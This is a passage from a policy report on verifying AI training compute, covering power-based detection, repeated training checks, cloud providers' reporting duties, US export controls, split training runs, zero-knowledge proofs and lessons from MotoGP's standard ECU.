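As one alternative, Baker and colleagues suggest comparing each hour's physical trace, such as its pattern of power use, with the trace expected from the declared work. An operator who honestly declared a slow run could then account for all its hours. Power readings may be good enough to help, since the monitor in Kimpson's single-GPU experiment also detected training disguised in five ways.

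*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the power use of a whole data centre. With a meter that took two readings a second, its method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The paper then tested eight disguises. The most effective hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of those runs. In small-scale training, the same disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to produce an equally good model.

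These results are simulated, and measurements from a real data centre may be harder to interpret. The results still suggest that one fairly simple meter could make hidden training expensive without the operator's cooperation inside the chip. However, the meter would not identify the model or show whether two periods of training belonged to the same run.

### Crediting work to the right run

To establish that, the regulator could repeat part of the declared work, as Shavit proposed. Where chips save no snapshots, it could use checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers regularly save during training. It would choose pairs of consecutive checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them, and test whether the result is close enough to the later checkpoint.

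The regulator can repeat a random sample of a run instead of all of it. Suppose the run has 1,000 stretches and the developer has misdescribed 100 of them. A random sample of 20 has about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of those 100. Smaller deceptions are much harder to catch this way. If the developer has misdescribed only ten stretches, the chance falls to about 18 per cent.

For a large model such as Llama 3.1 405B, even a 2 per cent sample would take about 617,000 chip-hours, or nearly 26 days on 1,000 chips. The chips would also have to be in a facility that both the regulator and the developer trusted, since the regulator would be handling the developer's model and the developer would want to make sure nothing leaked.

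A matching result does not prove the declaration true either. Baker and colleagues distinguish two requirements. The declared work must produce the claimed result, and it must be impractical to produce a convincing declaration without doing that work. Repeating the training can test only the first requirement. For the second, they suggest further checks, such as whether the order of the training data was random and whether the model remembers the data it was trained on last as well as expected. Researchers have no proof that any set of such checks would catch every false declaration.

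The slight variation between honest repeats is less of a problem, because it was small compared with the signs of a false declaration in the limited experiments that Baker and colleagues cite.

Repeated training and compute accounting depend on each other. Accounting works only if the declared jobs are real, which repeated training checks, because an overstated job would make the unexplained hours look fewer than they are. A developer whose hours are nearly all explained has little spare compute for preparing a false record of its training.

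### The six-layer proposal

Baker and colleagues looked for ways to combine these checks so that no single failure would defeat them. They considered states that might cheat on an agreement covering thousands of chips used for months, and interviewed 18 experts. Their proposal has six layers:

1. Security features inside the AI chips, such as attestation and secure boot.
2. Devices that record data passing between chips.
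3. Sensors outside the chips that measure things like power, combined with repeated training.
4. Programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. Work by national intelligence agencies.

Each layer would need ways to confirm declared work, test whether that work follows the rules, find undeclared work at known data centres, and find hidden groups of chips. A full version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance alone, but Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade the first three until much more research is done. The last three are closer to ready, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

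A system is also only about as strong as its weakest check, because a cheat will choose the easiest way around it. Suppose a regulator has a 90 per cent chance of catching an altered counter but a 30 per cent chance of noticing missing chips. A cheating developer would leave chips out of its report, and a better counter would not help the regulator find them. A second, independent method with a 50 per cent chance of finding missing chips would raise the overall chance to 65 per cent.

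That calculation holds only if the methods are independent. Two reports signed by the same faulty chip are no better than one. Formula 1's second fuel-flow meter had a similar limitation because it used the same measuring principle as the first.

Staff can provide a more independent check because altering chips or hiding a data centre takes many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini, and those lists probably omit many people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues warn that this check may weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

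### Readiness and cost

Ansari rated 20 possible mechanisms in April 2026. Those rated "near-term" need engineering but no basic research, while those rated "needs research" are plausible but have no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Rating | Published estimate or main practical demand |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre inspections | Usable now | Many trained inspectors |
| Chip registry | Near-term | Records for new and existing chips |
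| Location checks by reply time | Near-term | Under $1 million to set up and run for several years |
| Attestation | Near-term commercially; needs research for use against states | Stronger protection against physical attack |
| Operation counter on the chip | Needs research | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread widely |
| Repeating declared training | Needs research | Computers that both sides trust |

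If development of the counter had begun when Ansari's ratings appeared, the counter would become widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. The extra circuits might take up little of the chip. One design puts 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, with fewer than 40,000 transistors per block. The total is fewer than 400 million transistors, or less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that protection against physical attacks would require larger blocks.

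Research funding has been small compared with the value of the hardware involved. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants for the FlexHEG approach in 2024 and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms in general.

A regulator could begin without an on-chip counter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that more physical access can often make up for missing technology, and that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. But inspections need staff. Avellar and Grunewald report that the US export-control agency is already short of resources, and that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would not fully solve this.

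### What an accurate count would leave open

Even if all these checks worked and a regulator knew that a model had taken exactly 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, the regulator would still not know what the model could do.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train today could be matched in three years with 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup>, an eighth of the EU threshold. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives it some of the larger model's ability for much less compute. Further training for a particular purpose typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute, according to research that Ansari cites, yet it can considerably change what a model can do.

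Reinforcement learning makes the total harder to interpret, even when the counter includes all the generated answers. A FLOP spent on reinforcement learning with difficult problems may improve a model more or less than a FLOP spent on training with ordinary text, but the report counts them equally.

A training total does not include the compute used to run the model after training. A model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP to generate 1,000 tokens, and about 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> if it works through a problem for 100,000 tokens before answering. The longer attempt may solve problems that the shorter one cannot, although the training total is the same.

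Some critics think these changes make fixed thresholds useless. Ansari quotes one who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and another who calls the EU's 10<sup>25</sup> threshold "structurally obsolete". Ansari thinks regulators will have to keep adjusting compute limits and eventually add tests of what models can do.

Defenders reply that the most advanced models still need enormous amounts of hardware. O'Gara and colleagues reported in 2025 that developers typically used more than 100,000 H100s for such models. Baker and colleagues argued the same year that frontier development still required thousands of chips, despite reasoning models and the efficient Chinese model DeepSeek R1. O'Gara and colleagues also note that high-end AI chips were less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips made, so rules aimed at them would not affect most computing.

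Baker and colleagues want governments to see new abilities when they first appear in very large runs, and to prepare defences before smaller developers can reproduce those abilities. They do not expect compute limits to keep a given ability out of reach forever.

This is a good argument for using compute as a first filter to decide which models a regulator should test, but a poor one for treating a model below the threshold as safe, since most of the critics' examples are capable models with low compute counts. Computation at the time of use is the hardest case for the defenders, because it can make a model more capable after the regulator has finished reviewing its training.

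The filter also needs regular adjustment. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and review it periodically. The higher threshold would focus attention on the largest new runs, but it would no longer cover Llama 3.1 405B, even though that model's capabilities would not have changed.

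## What changes when a cloud provider owns the chips

A MotoGP team accepts inspection by entering the championship. The team runs its motorcycles itself at the circuit, even when a factory supplies them under contract, and any tyre-pressure penalty goes to its rider, so officials who find a bad reading know whom to hold responsible.

Renting divides these roles among three companies. The cloud provider owns the chips, the building and the network. The developer sends in its code and data and may never see the machines. A third company designed the chips and would control how a counter works. A compute report would need something from each of them, so a law would have to settle which company is responsible for which part.

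### Who could see and falsify what

| Party | Can see | Could falsify | Owes the others | Would answer for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The counter's design, firmware and signing keys, but not the work | Counts from every chip of one model, through faulty firmware or a hidden flaw | A counter that works as documented, and repairs if it does not | A miscount caused by the design |
| Cloud provider | The customer's account, chip-hours, power use and network traffic | Which chips a tenant used, and for how long | Complete records for the regulator and confidentiality for the tenant | Missing chips, or hours credited to the wrong tenant |
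| Tenant | Its code, data and model, and its total across all providers | Its identity, the type of work and the run it belongs to | True declarations to the provider and regulator | A false run label or an undeclared run |
| Regulator | What the others send and what its inspectors find | The final total or the verdict | A clear definition of what counts, and protection for what it receives | A leak or a mistake in adding up |

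The last column is one reasonable way to divide responsibility, not a description of existing law.

Physical tampering is harder to arrange than in racing when one company owns the chips and another uses them, because it would normally require the two to cooperate. A tenant that wants a low count cannot open the chips, and the provider, which can, usually gains nothing by hiding one customer's work. In MotoGP, a team that wants a false reading has the motorcycle in its own garage.

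The tenant's control over software depends on what it rents. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes two arrangements for a tenant that has a server to itself. In one, the provider keeps a layer of management software beneath the tenant's programs. In the other, called bare metal, the tenant is responsible for all the software and the provider controls only the network. If ordinary software could change a counter, the provider could change it under the first arrangement and the tenant could under the second, so the counter should be designed so that neither can.

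### What a provider can observe

Heim and colleagues studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers. They found that providers' access to information, and a tenant's ability to falsify it, varied widely:

- **Account details**, such as names, payment data and internet addresses. Providers already collect these, but a customer can fake many of them.
- **Billing records**, including the type and number of chips and the hours rented. A customer would find these extremely difficult or impossible to alter.
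- **Power use and traffic between servers.** Providers collect these to keep the equipment working. A tenant could disguise the pattern, but its work would probably run less efficiently.
- **Activity inside each server**, such as how busy the chips and their memory are. Some providers collect this, and a tenant could disguise it at a similar cost.
- **Code, data and training settings.** Providers normally cannot inspect these.

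Billing records are the best starting point for a compute threshold. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that providers can convert the chip-hours they bill into operations. Assuming the chips ran at full speed gives an upper limit on what the customer could have computed. An invoice is also more trustworthy than a developer's own total, because customers will object to being overbilled and providers lose money if they underbill.

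Providers are less certain about what kind of work a customer is doing. Heim and colleagues cite software that recognised AI workloads with 95 per cent accuracy, but think even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. Ansari adds that accuracy falls when a developer spreads training across providers. Heim and colleagues suggest asking large customers what they intend to run, comparing the answer with the measurements, and investigating unclear cases.

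#### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing keeps a tenant's code and data in a protected part of the hardware that even the provider cannot read. The provider still knows which chips the tenant rented, for how long, and how much power they drew, so it can still calculate the most compute the tenant could have used. But it cannot settle a dispute by examining the code, even if a court orders it to.

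A compute counter would need to work in this mode without weakening the protection. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that detailed activity readings could reveal information about a customer's data. One total per session would reveal much less than a reading every second, so the chip could release only the total, with an attestation.

US constitutional law may also limit what the government can demand. Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* that forcing providers to give access to user data may be an unconstitutional search, particularly if customers have protected it with encryption and confidential computing. This objection is strongest against a demand for code or data. A law that required providers to report only chip-hours and operation totals would intrude less, although they would still be handing over customer records.

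### The provider as an intermediary

Governments already require banks to check their customers and look for money laundering. Heim and colleagues propose a similar position for cloud providers, with four jobs:

1. Protect models and data from theft.
2. Keep records of who used how much compute.
3. Verify customers' identities and check their declarations about large workloads.
4. Refuse or cut off compute when a customer breaks the rules.

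In many cases the provider would keep the data it recorded and release it to the government only when the law required, for instance in response to a warrant, though a regulator might demand automatic reports on large training runs. This is closer to MotoGP's limited inspection than to a continuous feed. But MotoGP's inspector does not depend on the teams for income, whereas a provider would be checking the customers who pay it.

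The 2025 proposal *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would have cloud providers log all use under verified identities and refuse large amounts of compute to unverified customers. Regulators would inspect the logs and the providers' system configurations.

Later work is more sceptical. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection that customer identification conflicts with other regulation, including privacy rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that governing through intermediaries is necessary but insufficient. It points out that identity checks suit a few large customers with long jobs better than huge numbers of small, automated requests to finished models. It also cites an argument that capable models with open weights make the approach partly obsolete, because people can run them without a major cloud provider.

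The objections about automated requests and open weights concern the use of finished models more than their training. A training run above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP typically needs thousands of chips for weeks, and few customers rent that many. Heim and colleagues answer the privacy objection similarly, saying that their scheme would cover a small number of companies, while laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals. That answer would not work for a rule covering every customer, which is close to what the United States proposed in 2024.

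### US rules for cloud customers

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who used their services to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. American developers had to report their own large runs, but the order did not specify how anyone would check them. It also required companies to disclose any computing cluster with a fast enough internal network and a capacity of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second.

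In January 2024, the department proposed that US providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little compute they used. According to Heim and colleagues, critics thought this would harm privacy and US competitiveness while doing little against cyber threats. Heim and colleagues wanted a scheme that covered Americans too, but only customers with enough compute for the most advanced models.

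President Trump revoked the order in 2025, and the department does not appear to have finalized the customer-identification rule. As of early December 2026, no general federal rule appears to require cloud providers to report their customers' training compute.

#### The turn to export controls

The United States has instead extended customer checks through its chip export controls, which are run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS took the position that these controls did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could therefore rent one in another country.

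The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) told cloud providers to treat it as a warning sign if they were helping certain foreign customers train advanced models. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS the authority to require a licence for remote access to advanced chips. Senator McCormick's office (2025) argued that BIS had no such authority. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argued that the Senate version defined cloud infrastructure too narrowly. In late July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) still described the bill as moving through Congress.

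The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has meanwhile tightened the rules on the chips themselves. In January 2026, it published conditions for certain chip exports to China, one of which requires the recipient to screen its own remote customers (Federal Register, 2026). In May, its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even if the recipient is outside China.

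The broadest change took effect on 19 November. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to supply a significant amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. The rule applies wherever the data centre is. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. A data centre that was already supplying such companies has 90 days to get a licence if it wants to continue.

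Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

This rule limits capacity, not the computation performed. At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s would take more than a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A provider can comply without counting any operations, so the rule creates little demand for an on-chip counter. It does push providers to find out who ultimately owns their customers, information that a system of compute reports would also need.

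#### Data centres in other countries

The export rule lets the United States regulate foreign data centres through the American technology inside them. A reporting duty would be harder to extend abroad, because the provider, the tenant and the data centre may each be subject to a different government.

Heim and colleagues describe earlier conflicts of this kind. In 2018, Congress passed the CLOUD Act after US authorities had trouble obtaining data that American providers stored abroad. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States. Compute reports could provoke similar disputes, especially if a government feared that a rival would use them for intelligence.

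Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the government of the tenant's home country, which would then share agreed information with the United States. This could work between allies, especially if the report contained little more than a name and a total. It would be much less useful if the tenant's government wanted to hide the run.

Renting out chips gives governments some control that selling them does not. Heim and Egan note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that export controls govern a chip's first destination but do not directly control where it goes afterwards. A cloud provider can keep restricting access based on the customer's location or legal jurisdiction. But if only a few countries impose such restrictions, customers can move their work elsewhere.

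### One run split between two providers

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and splits the work equally between two providers. It rents 4,000 H100s from each and runs them at 40 per cent utilisation for about 51 days. Each provider's counters correctly record 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Neither provider sees a run above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, although the model has passed that threshold.

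The developer could do the two halves one after the other, moving the partly trained model from one provider to the next, or train at both sites at once and combine the results at intervals. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that newer training methods make simultaneous training easier because the sites need to communicate less often. Providers would struggle to detect it without sharing information.

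Crude billing data would work better here than a perfect counter. Each provider would bill about 4.9 million chip-hours, enough for 1.75 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at full speed. Neither could rule out a run above the threshold from its invoices alone, so each would have a reason to question the developer. An accurate count of 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would remove that reason. However, the billing method would also flag an honest developer whose whole run took 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The developer in the example could also avoid being flagged by using four providers, since each one's bill would then allow for at most 8.75 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

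Heim and colleagues recommend recording the speed of computation as well as the total. At the speed in the example, each group of 4,000 chips could reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 73 days, so a provider could question the customer early. A patient developer could keep the speed low by renting fewer chips for longer.

They also argue that a well-placed threshold makes splitting impractical. If the threshold is slightly above the largest existing models, and the next generation needs about ten times as much compute, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each part below it, and few providers have enough chips. This argument does not apply to the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which Llama 3.1 405B exceeded almost fourfold in 2024. A developer could split a run only slightly above that threshold between two providers and keep both parts below it.

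#### Putting the total back together

A duty that begins at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP therefore needs a way to connect the two reports. There are three main options:

- **A common run identifier.** The developer declares the run in advance and receives a number from the regulator. Both providers attach that number to their reports, so the regulator can add the two halves. A dishonest developer could still declare two separate runs.
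- **A duty on the tenant.** The developer must report the total across all its providers. The EU threshold already applies to a model's cumulative training compute, but Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), note that enforcement relies on developers' own reports.
- **A body that adds the reports.** Every provider sends it each large customer's total, and it adds those that belong to the same customer. Providers would have to report amounts well below 10<sup>25</sup>. If reporting began at 10<sup>24</sup>, the developer would need at least 15 providers to keep every part below that level.

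The body that adds up compute use would have to know which accounts to count together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends assuming that one actor may be coordinating all of a provider's apparently separate customers. Ownership checks would catch subsidiaries more easily than independent companies working together in secret.

A customer's total may also cover several models. A developer that trained ten unrelated models with 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP each would have 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on its account, but none of the models would be above the threshold. The regulator would need run identifiers to distinguish this developer from one that had split a single large run.

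The tenant should have the main duty to report, because only the tenant is certain to know the total compute it used. Providers should report the identifier and the compute they supplied, and the regulator should ask about any large amount that the tenant's declarations do not explain. If the developer in the example declared two small runs, the regulator would at least see both on the same account and could ask for evidence that they produced different models.

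Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic about catching split runs from providers' data. Their detection method relies on what they consider realistic assumptions about cloud providers' capabilities, and they report that it efficiently detects the evasion scenarios they analysed. Providers would still have to pool information about their customers, which could reveal trade secrets and raise competition-law problems. A public body could receive the data without sharing it with rival providers.

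The November export rule addresses one kind of splitting. According to Morrison Foerster, it adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to operate as a single unit. Under that wording, a customer would seem to stay below the limit if it rented just under that amount from each of two unconnected providers.

### When the provider has an interest in the result

An invoice is good evidence of compute use only while the provider and tenant have opposing interests. In 2024, Heim and colleagues pointed to Google, which built data centres for its own AI products, and to the close financial ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic. They warned of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such cases. The US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into these partnerships that January.

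A provider that expects to profit from a tenant's model might not want a regulator to delay that model. The provider and tenant could also settle part of the bill through investments or computing credits, so the payment would be a less reliable guide to the hours used. They would then have the motive and the physical access to falsify a count.

A provider might also have the opposite motive if it builds its own models, because some of its tenants would then be competitors. A duty to check their work could give it an excuse to study their plans or delay their training. MotoGP limits a similar risk from Marelli by keeping the inspection computer under the Technical Director's control. In the cloud, chips could encrypt their reports so that only the regulator could read them. The provider would still know how many chips its rival had rented, but it would learn nothing more from the counter.

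Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, licences for providers, and limits on the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude. A regulator could also compare a provider's reports with records the provider does not control, such as chip makers' sales records. That comparison would be especially valuable if the provider and tenant were the same company.

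### Millions of chips instead of a few dozen motorcycles

MotoGP officials deal with a few dozen motorcycles in one paddock, while millions of AI chips run day and night in many countries.

The reports would be small, but investigating missing or inconsistent ones would take work. If a million chips reported daily and one report in a thousand had such a problem, the regulator would have 1,000 cases to explain every day. Most would probably come from broken chips and interrupted jobs, but nobody could tell that from the reports alone.

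Rented chips also pass from one customer to another. Heim and colleagues note that providers bill for some servers in periods as short as a second and reserve others for months. One chip might serve several customers in a day, and the provider would have to record its counter each time the customer changed. Providers can also divide a server among customers, though the largest AI jobs usually have servers to themselves.

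A regulator could leave most of this detail to the providers. Each would add up the reports from its own chips and submit one total for every customer above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, a customer would need about 1,000 H100s for a month to reach that level, so most customers would never appear. The provider would keep the individual chip reports, and inspectors would check random samples. The regulator would then supervise a limited number of providers instead of millions of chips, but it would depend on those providers much more than the Technical Director depends on any team.

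### Developers that own their chips

Some developers train models in their own data centres. Heim and colleagues give Meta as an example of a company that uses most of its computing power itself. Such a developer is in nearly the same position as a racing team, because it runs the machines, keeps the records and would answer for a false report. It also knows its total compute use and has no cloud customers whose secrets it must protect. A regulator could apply MotoGP's procedure fairly directly, by naming the run and the chips and reading only the relevant counts.

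If an AI developer used its own chips, the regulator would lose the separate evidence that a cloud provider can supply, such as invoices. The developer would have both a reason to lower the count and physical access to the chips, so tamper protection and physical inspections would matter more than they do for rented chips. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and whistleblower schemes, and compare the problem to supervising corporations that run their own banks. They also insist that a company should not escape the rules by describing its computing as internal.

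A developer can train a model partly on its own chips and partly on rented ones. If it performed 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on each set, the provider's report would cover only half the run. A reporting duty on whoever trains the model would cover the full run, regardless of who owned the chips.

### Proving a total without exposing the work

A count of operations reveals little about a model, but it is difficult to prove that the count belongs to the declared run without showing the provider or regulator the developer's code, data or weights.

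One approach is confidential computing, in which approved software could check the run inside the protected part of the chip and release only a signed result. The regulator would have to trust the chip maker and the hardware's security. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that using this method to audit training was less explored than using it to audit finished models.

A zero-knowledge proof instead uses mathematics to let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a developer could prove that two hidden numbers add up to less than 10<sup>25</sup>. This would let two providers and a tenant check a combined total without disclosing the separate amounts, but it would not prove that the amounts were correct. That would require proving facts about the training itself.

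Such proofs have been far too slow for large training runs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that the fastest earlier system took up to 15 minutes to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters. A large run has millions of forward and backward passes, often through much bigger models. They also cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that the proofs would add about 500,000 times the computation of the training itself, so proving one day of training would take nearly 1,400 years on the same hardware.

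Another flaw in the earlier systems was that the proof covered a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. The systems converted a model's numbers into a form that allowed exact arithmetic, whereas GPUs round their results as they go.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving a random sample of the actual calculation:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, training data and starting weights.
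2. During training, the chips hash selected intermediate results at every step. A device on the network separately hashes the traffic between servers.
3. An auditor chooses a step, and the developer reloads the saved weights and repeats it.
4. The developer's software proves that the repeated step matches the published hashes and that a random selection of its calculations is correct. The auditor does not see the underlying data or weights.

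The network device provides evidence that does not come from the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would prefer a device that belongs to the auditor, with a network card running signed firmware as a weaker option. The cloud provider could install either in a rented data centre, so the provider would be a useful witness if it had no stake in the tenant.

The repeated step has to match the original exactly. In tests on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, making the calculations repeatable slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the hashing would add another 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. For a training run costing $100 million, they put the total at $2 million to $10 million. The upper half of that range exceeds the 5 per cent that Petrie and Aarne thought developers would tolerate if regulation required it.

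Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that they could have a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, and listed 13 open problems. Their initial design leaves out reinforcement learning and models that use only part of their parameters for each token. It also leaves out training across several data centres, so it could not prove the total for the run split between two providers.

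A regulator that wanted to keep a tenant's work private would have to compare the tenant's declarations with the providers' invoices for now, and also with signed counts from the chips once those exist. If these disagreed, an inspector might have to examine the training records in a facility the tenant trusted.

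## Who could make standard reporting compulsory

A reliable compute counter would still need someone with the power to get it into the chips. Dorna had that power over MotoGP machines, but it could not simply order manufacturers to adopt a common system. Honda threatened to leave, and the manufacturers did not all use one until 2016.

### How MotoGP got its standard

In autumn 2012, Honda openly warned that it could quit the championship over a standard ECU. Ducati and Yamaha also had reservations, according to Tremayne in *MotoGP's ECU row*. The factories said they raced mainly to develop technology for road motorcycles, much of it electronic. Dorna's Corrado Cecchinelli only partly agreed, replying that factories also did plenty on track that was useless for production and that racing was partly marketing.

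Honda's threat to leave MotoGP lost much of its force when Dorna took over the rival World Superbike Championship from 2013, because Dorna could introduce a standard ECU there too. An AI developer that disliked one country's reporting rule might likewise train its models in another, but its threat to leave would be much weaker if the other countries with enough chips and electricity had the same rule.

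British Superbikes, a smaller series, had already shown that a standard ECU could work. It offered one as an option in 2010 and made it compulsory in 2012, with six manufacturers taking part. Its director, Stuart Higgs, told Tremayne that people had insisted no single unit would suit such different engines, and that they had been wrong.

MotoGP's standard ECU was also optional at first. In 2013, small teams could take Marelli's ECU and the official software as a single package. Cecchinelli told Cycle News that these teams could have a free session to set the system up for their motorcycles.

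#### The bargain of 2014

The 2014 rules made the hardware compulsory and put a price on keeping one's own software. Asphalt & Rubber's *2014 MotoGP Rule Cheat Sheet* sets out the terms:

| | Open | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Official | Manufacturer's own |
| Fuel per race | 24 litres | 20 litres |
| Engines per season | 12 | 5 |
| Engine design | Can change from one engine to the next | Fixed for the season |
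| Testing by race riders | Any circuit, until 120 tyres run out | Three official tests and one chosen circuit |
| Tyres | Softest and medium | Medium and hard |

Eleven riders entered under the Open rules and twelve under the Factory rules. Most Open teams fitted tanks of only 22 or 23 litres, so the extra fuel allowance was worth less than its size suggests. The freedom to test and redesign the engine was more valuable, at least to a manufacturer with a slow motorcycle.

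Ducati was such a manufacturer, having not won a race since 2010. Over the winter it helped develop Marelli's official software, then announced that it would enter the Open category, which annoyed Honda. Autosport's *MotoGP to adopt control ECU for all entrants from 2016* explains that Dorna had intended the category as a cheaper option for independent teams, but now a factory was about to get its benefits.

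The Grand Prix Commission changed the rules on 18 March 2014, more than two weeks after the deadline for choosing a category. Any factory without a dry-weather win in the previous year could now have the Open category's fuel, engines, tyres and testing while still running its own software, so Ducati no longer needed to switch categories. Under the text that Roadracing World printed, Ducati's fuel would be cut to 22 litres if it took one win, two second places or three podiums in the dry, and it would also lose the softer tyres if it won three times.

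In the same decision, the commission made the official software compulsory for everyone from 2016. The rewards had appealed to Ducati, which was losing, but Honda and Yamaha were winning with their own software and had little reason to give it up for more fuel. A government that offered AI developers benefits for adopting a counter could face the same problem, since the developers with the largest training runs might need the benefits least.

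#### Writing the common software

The factories got a say in what they would have to use, in return for freezing their own software in mid-2015. Under the rules that photo.gp reproduces, a factory that refused the freeze would stay out of the development programme until it agreed. Manufacturers that were new to the class in 2015 could keep developing their own software until the end of that season.

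In Asphalt & Rubber's *Q&A*, Cecchinelli said that each manufacturer would have one or two people with access to a private website, where they could request changes and see everyone else's requests. The factories chose not to take part until the freeze, because their requests would have revealed what their own software could do. Participants, but not the public, would be able to read the source code. Cecchinelli would decide which requests to accept.

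He wanted software that any competent engineer could use fully, even if it was not the most powerful available. Earlier that year, the Open teams had received an update that was very powerful but so complicated that Dorna soon dropped it. He also disliked software that let teams tune the motorcycle separately for every corner, because a factory could always get slightly better results by assigning more people to the job.

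Dorna's aims were lower costs and closer racing, not surveillance, and this probably made the standard easier to accept. Cecchinelli said in 2012 that the best software in the world might be only tenths or hundredths of a second faster than good software, but that bad software could be far slower, so every team had to keep spending.

### Who decides in MotoGP now

The Grand Prix Commission has four members with one vote each: the FIM, the teams' association, the manufacturers' association (MSMA) and the organiser, now called MotoGP Sports Entertainment Group, which chairs the meetings. Under the current FIM regulations, decisions need a simple majority, and the chair breaks ties. A decision takes effect only if the Permanent Bureau approves it. The bureau has one representative from the FIM and one from the organiser, and both must agree. It also appoints the Technical Director.

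Under the voting rules, the FIM and the organiser can pass a rule even if the teams and manufacturers both vote against it. The vote would be tied at two each, the organiser would break the tie, and the bureau would approve the result. In practice, the manufacturers are protected because the championship could not run without their motorcycles, which is why Honda's threat mattered.

Software is an exception, because the organiser cannot change the official software's strategies unless every MSMA manufacturer permanently entered in the championship agrees. It can maintain the software and fix bugs without asking them. If those manufacturers unanimously request a change, the organiser has to adopt it and they have to pay for it. This gives them much more control than Cecchinelli described in 2014, when he expected to make the final choice himself.

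A veto of this kind would be risky for a compute counter. For example, chip designers keep introducing new number formats, and the counter would need updates to include them. If every designer had to consent, one whose new format was missing from the count could block the update. A regulator could still usefully borrow the distinction between fixing a bug and changing a strategy, by letting designers repair the counter quickly but requiring public consultation before anyone changed what it counts.

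Marelli supplies the ECU, but it has no vote on the commission, and others decide what the ECU must do. NVIDIA would have more power under a law on chip counters, because it would design the counter, sell the chips and lobby the legislators who wrote the rule.

### Laws that already use a compute threshold

The European Union has the power most like MotoGP's control over who can race. A company that wants to offer a model on the EU market has to follow the AI Act, no matter where it trained the model. If the training uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks and include the amount of compute in the technical documentation it keeps.

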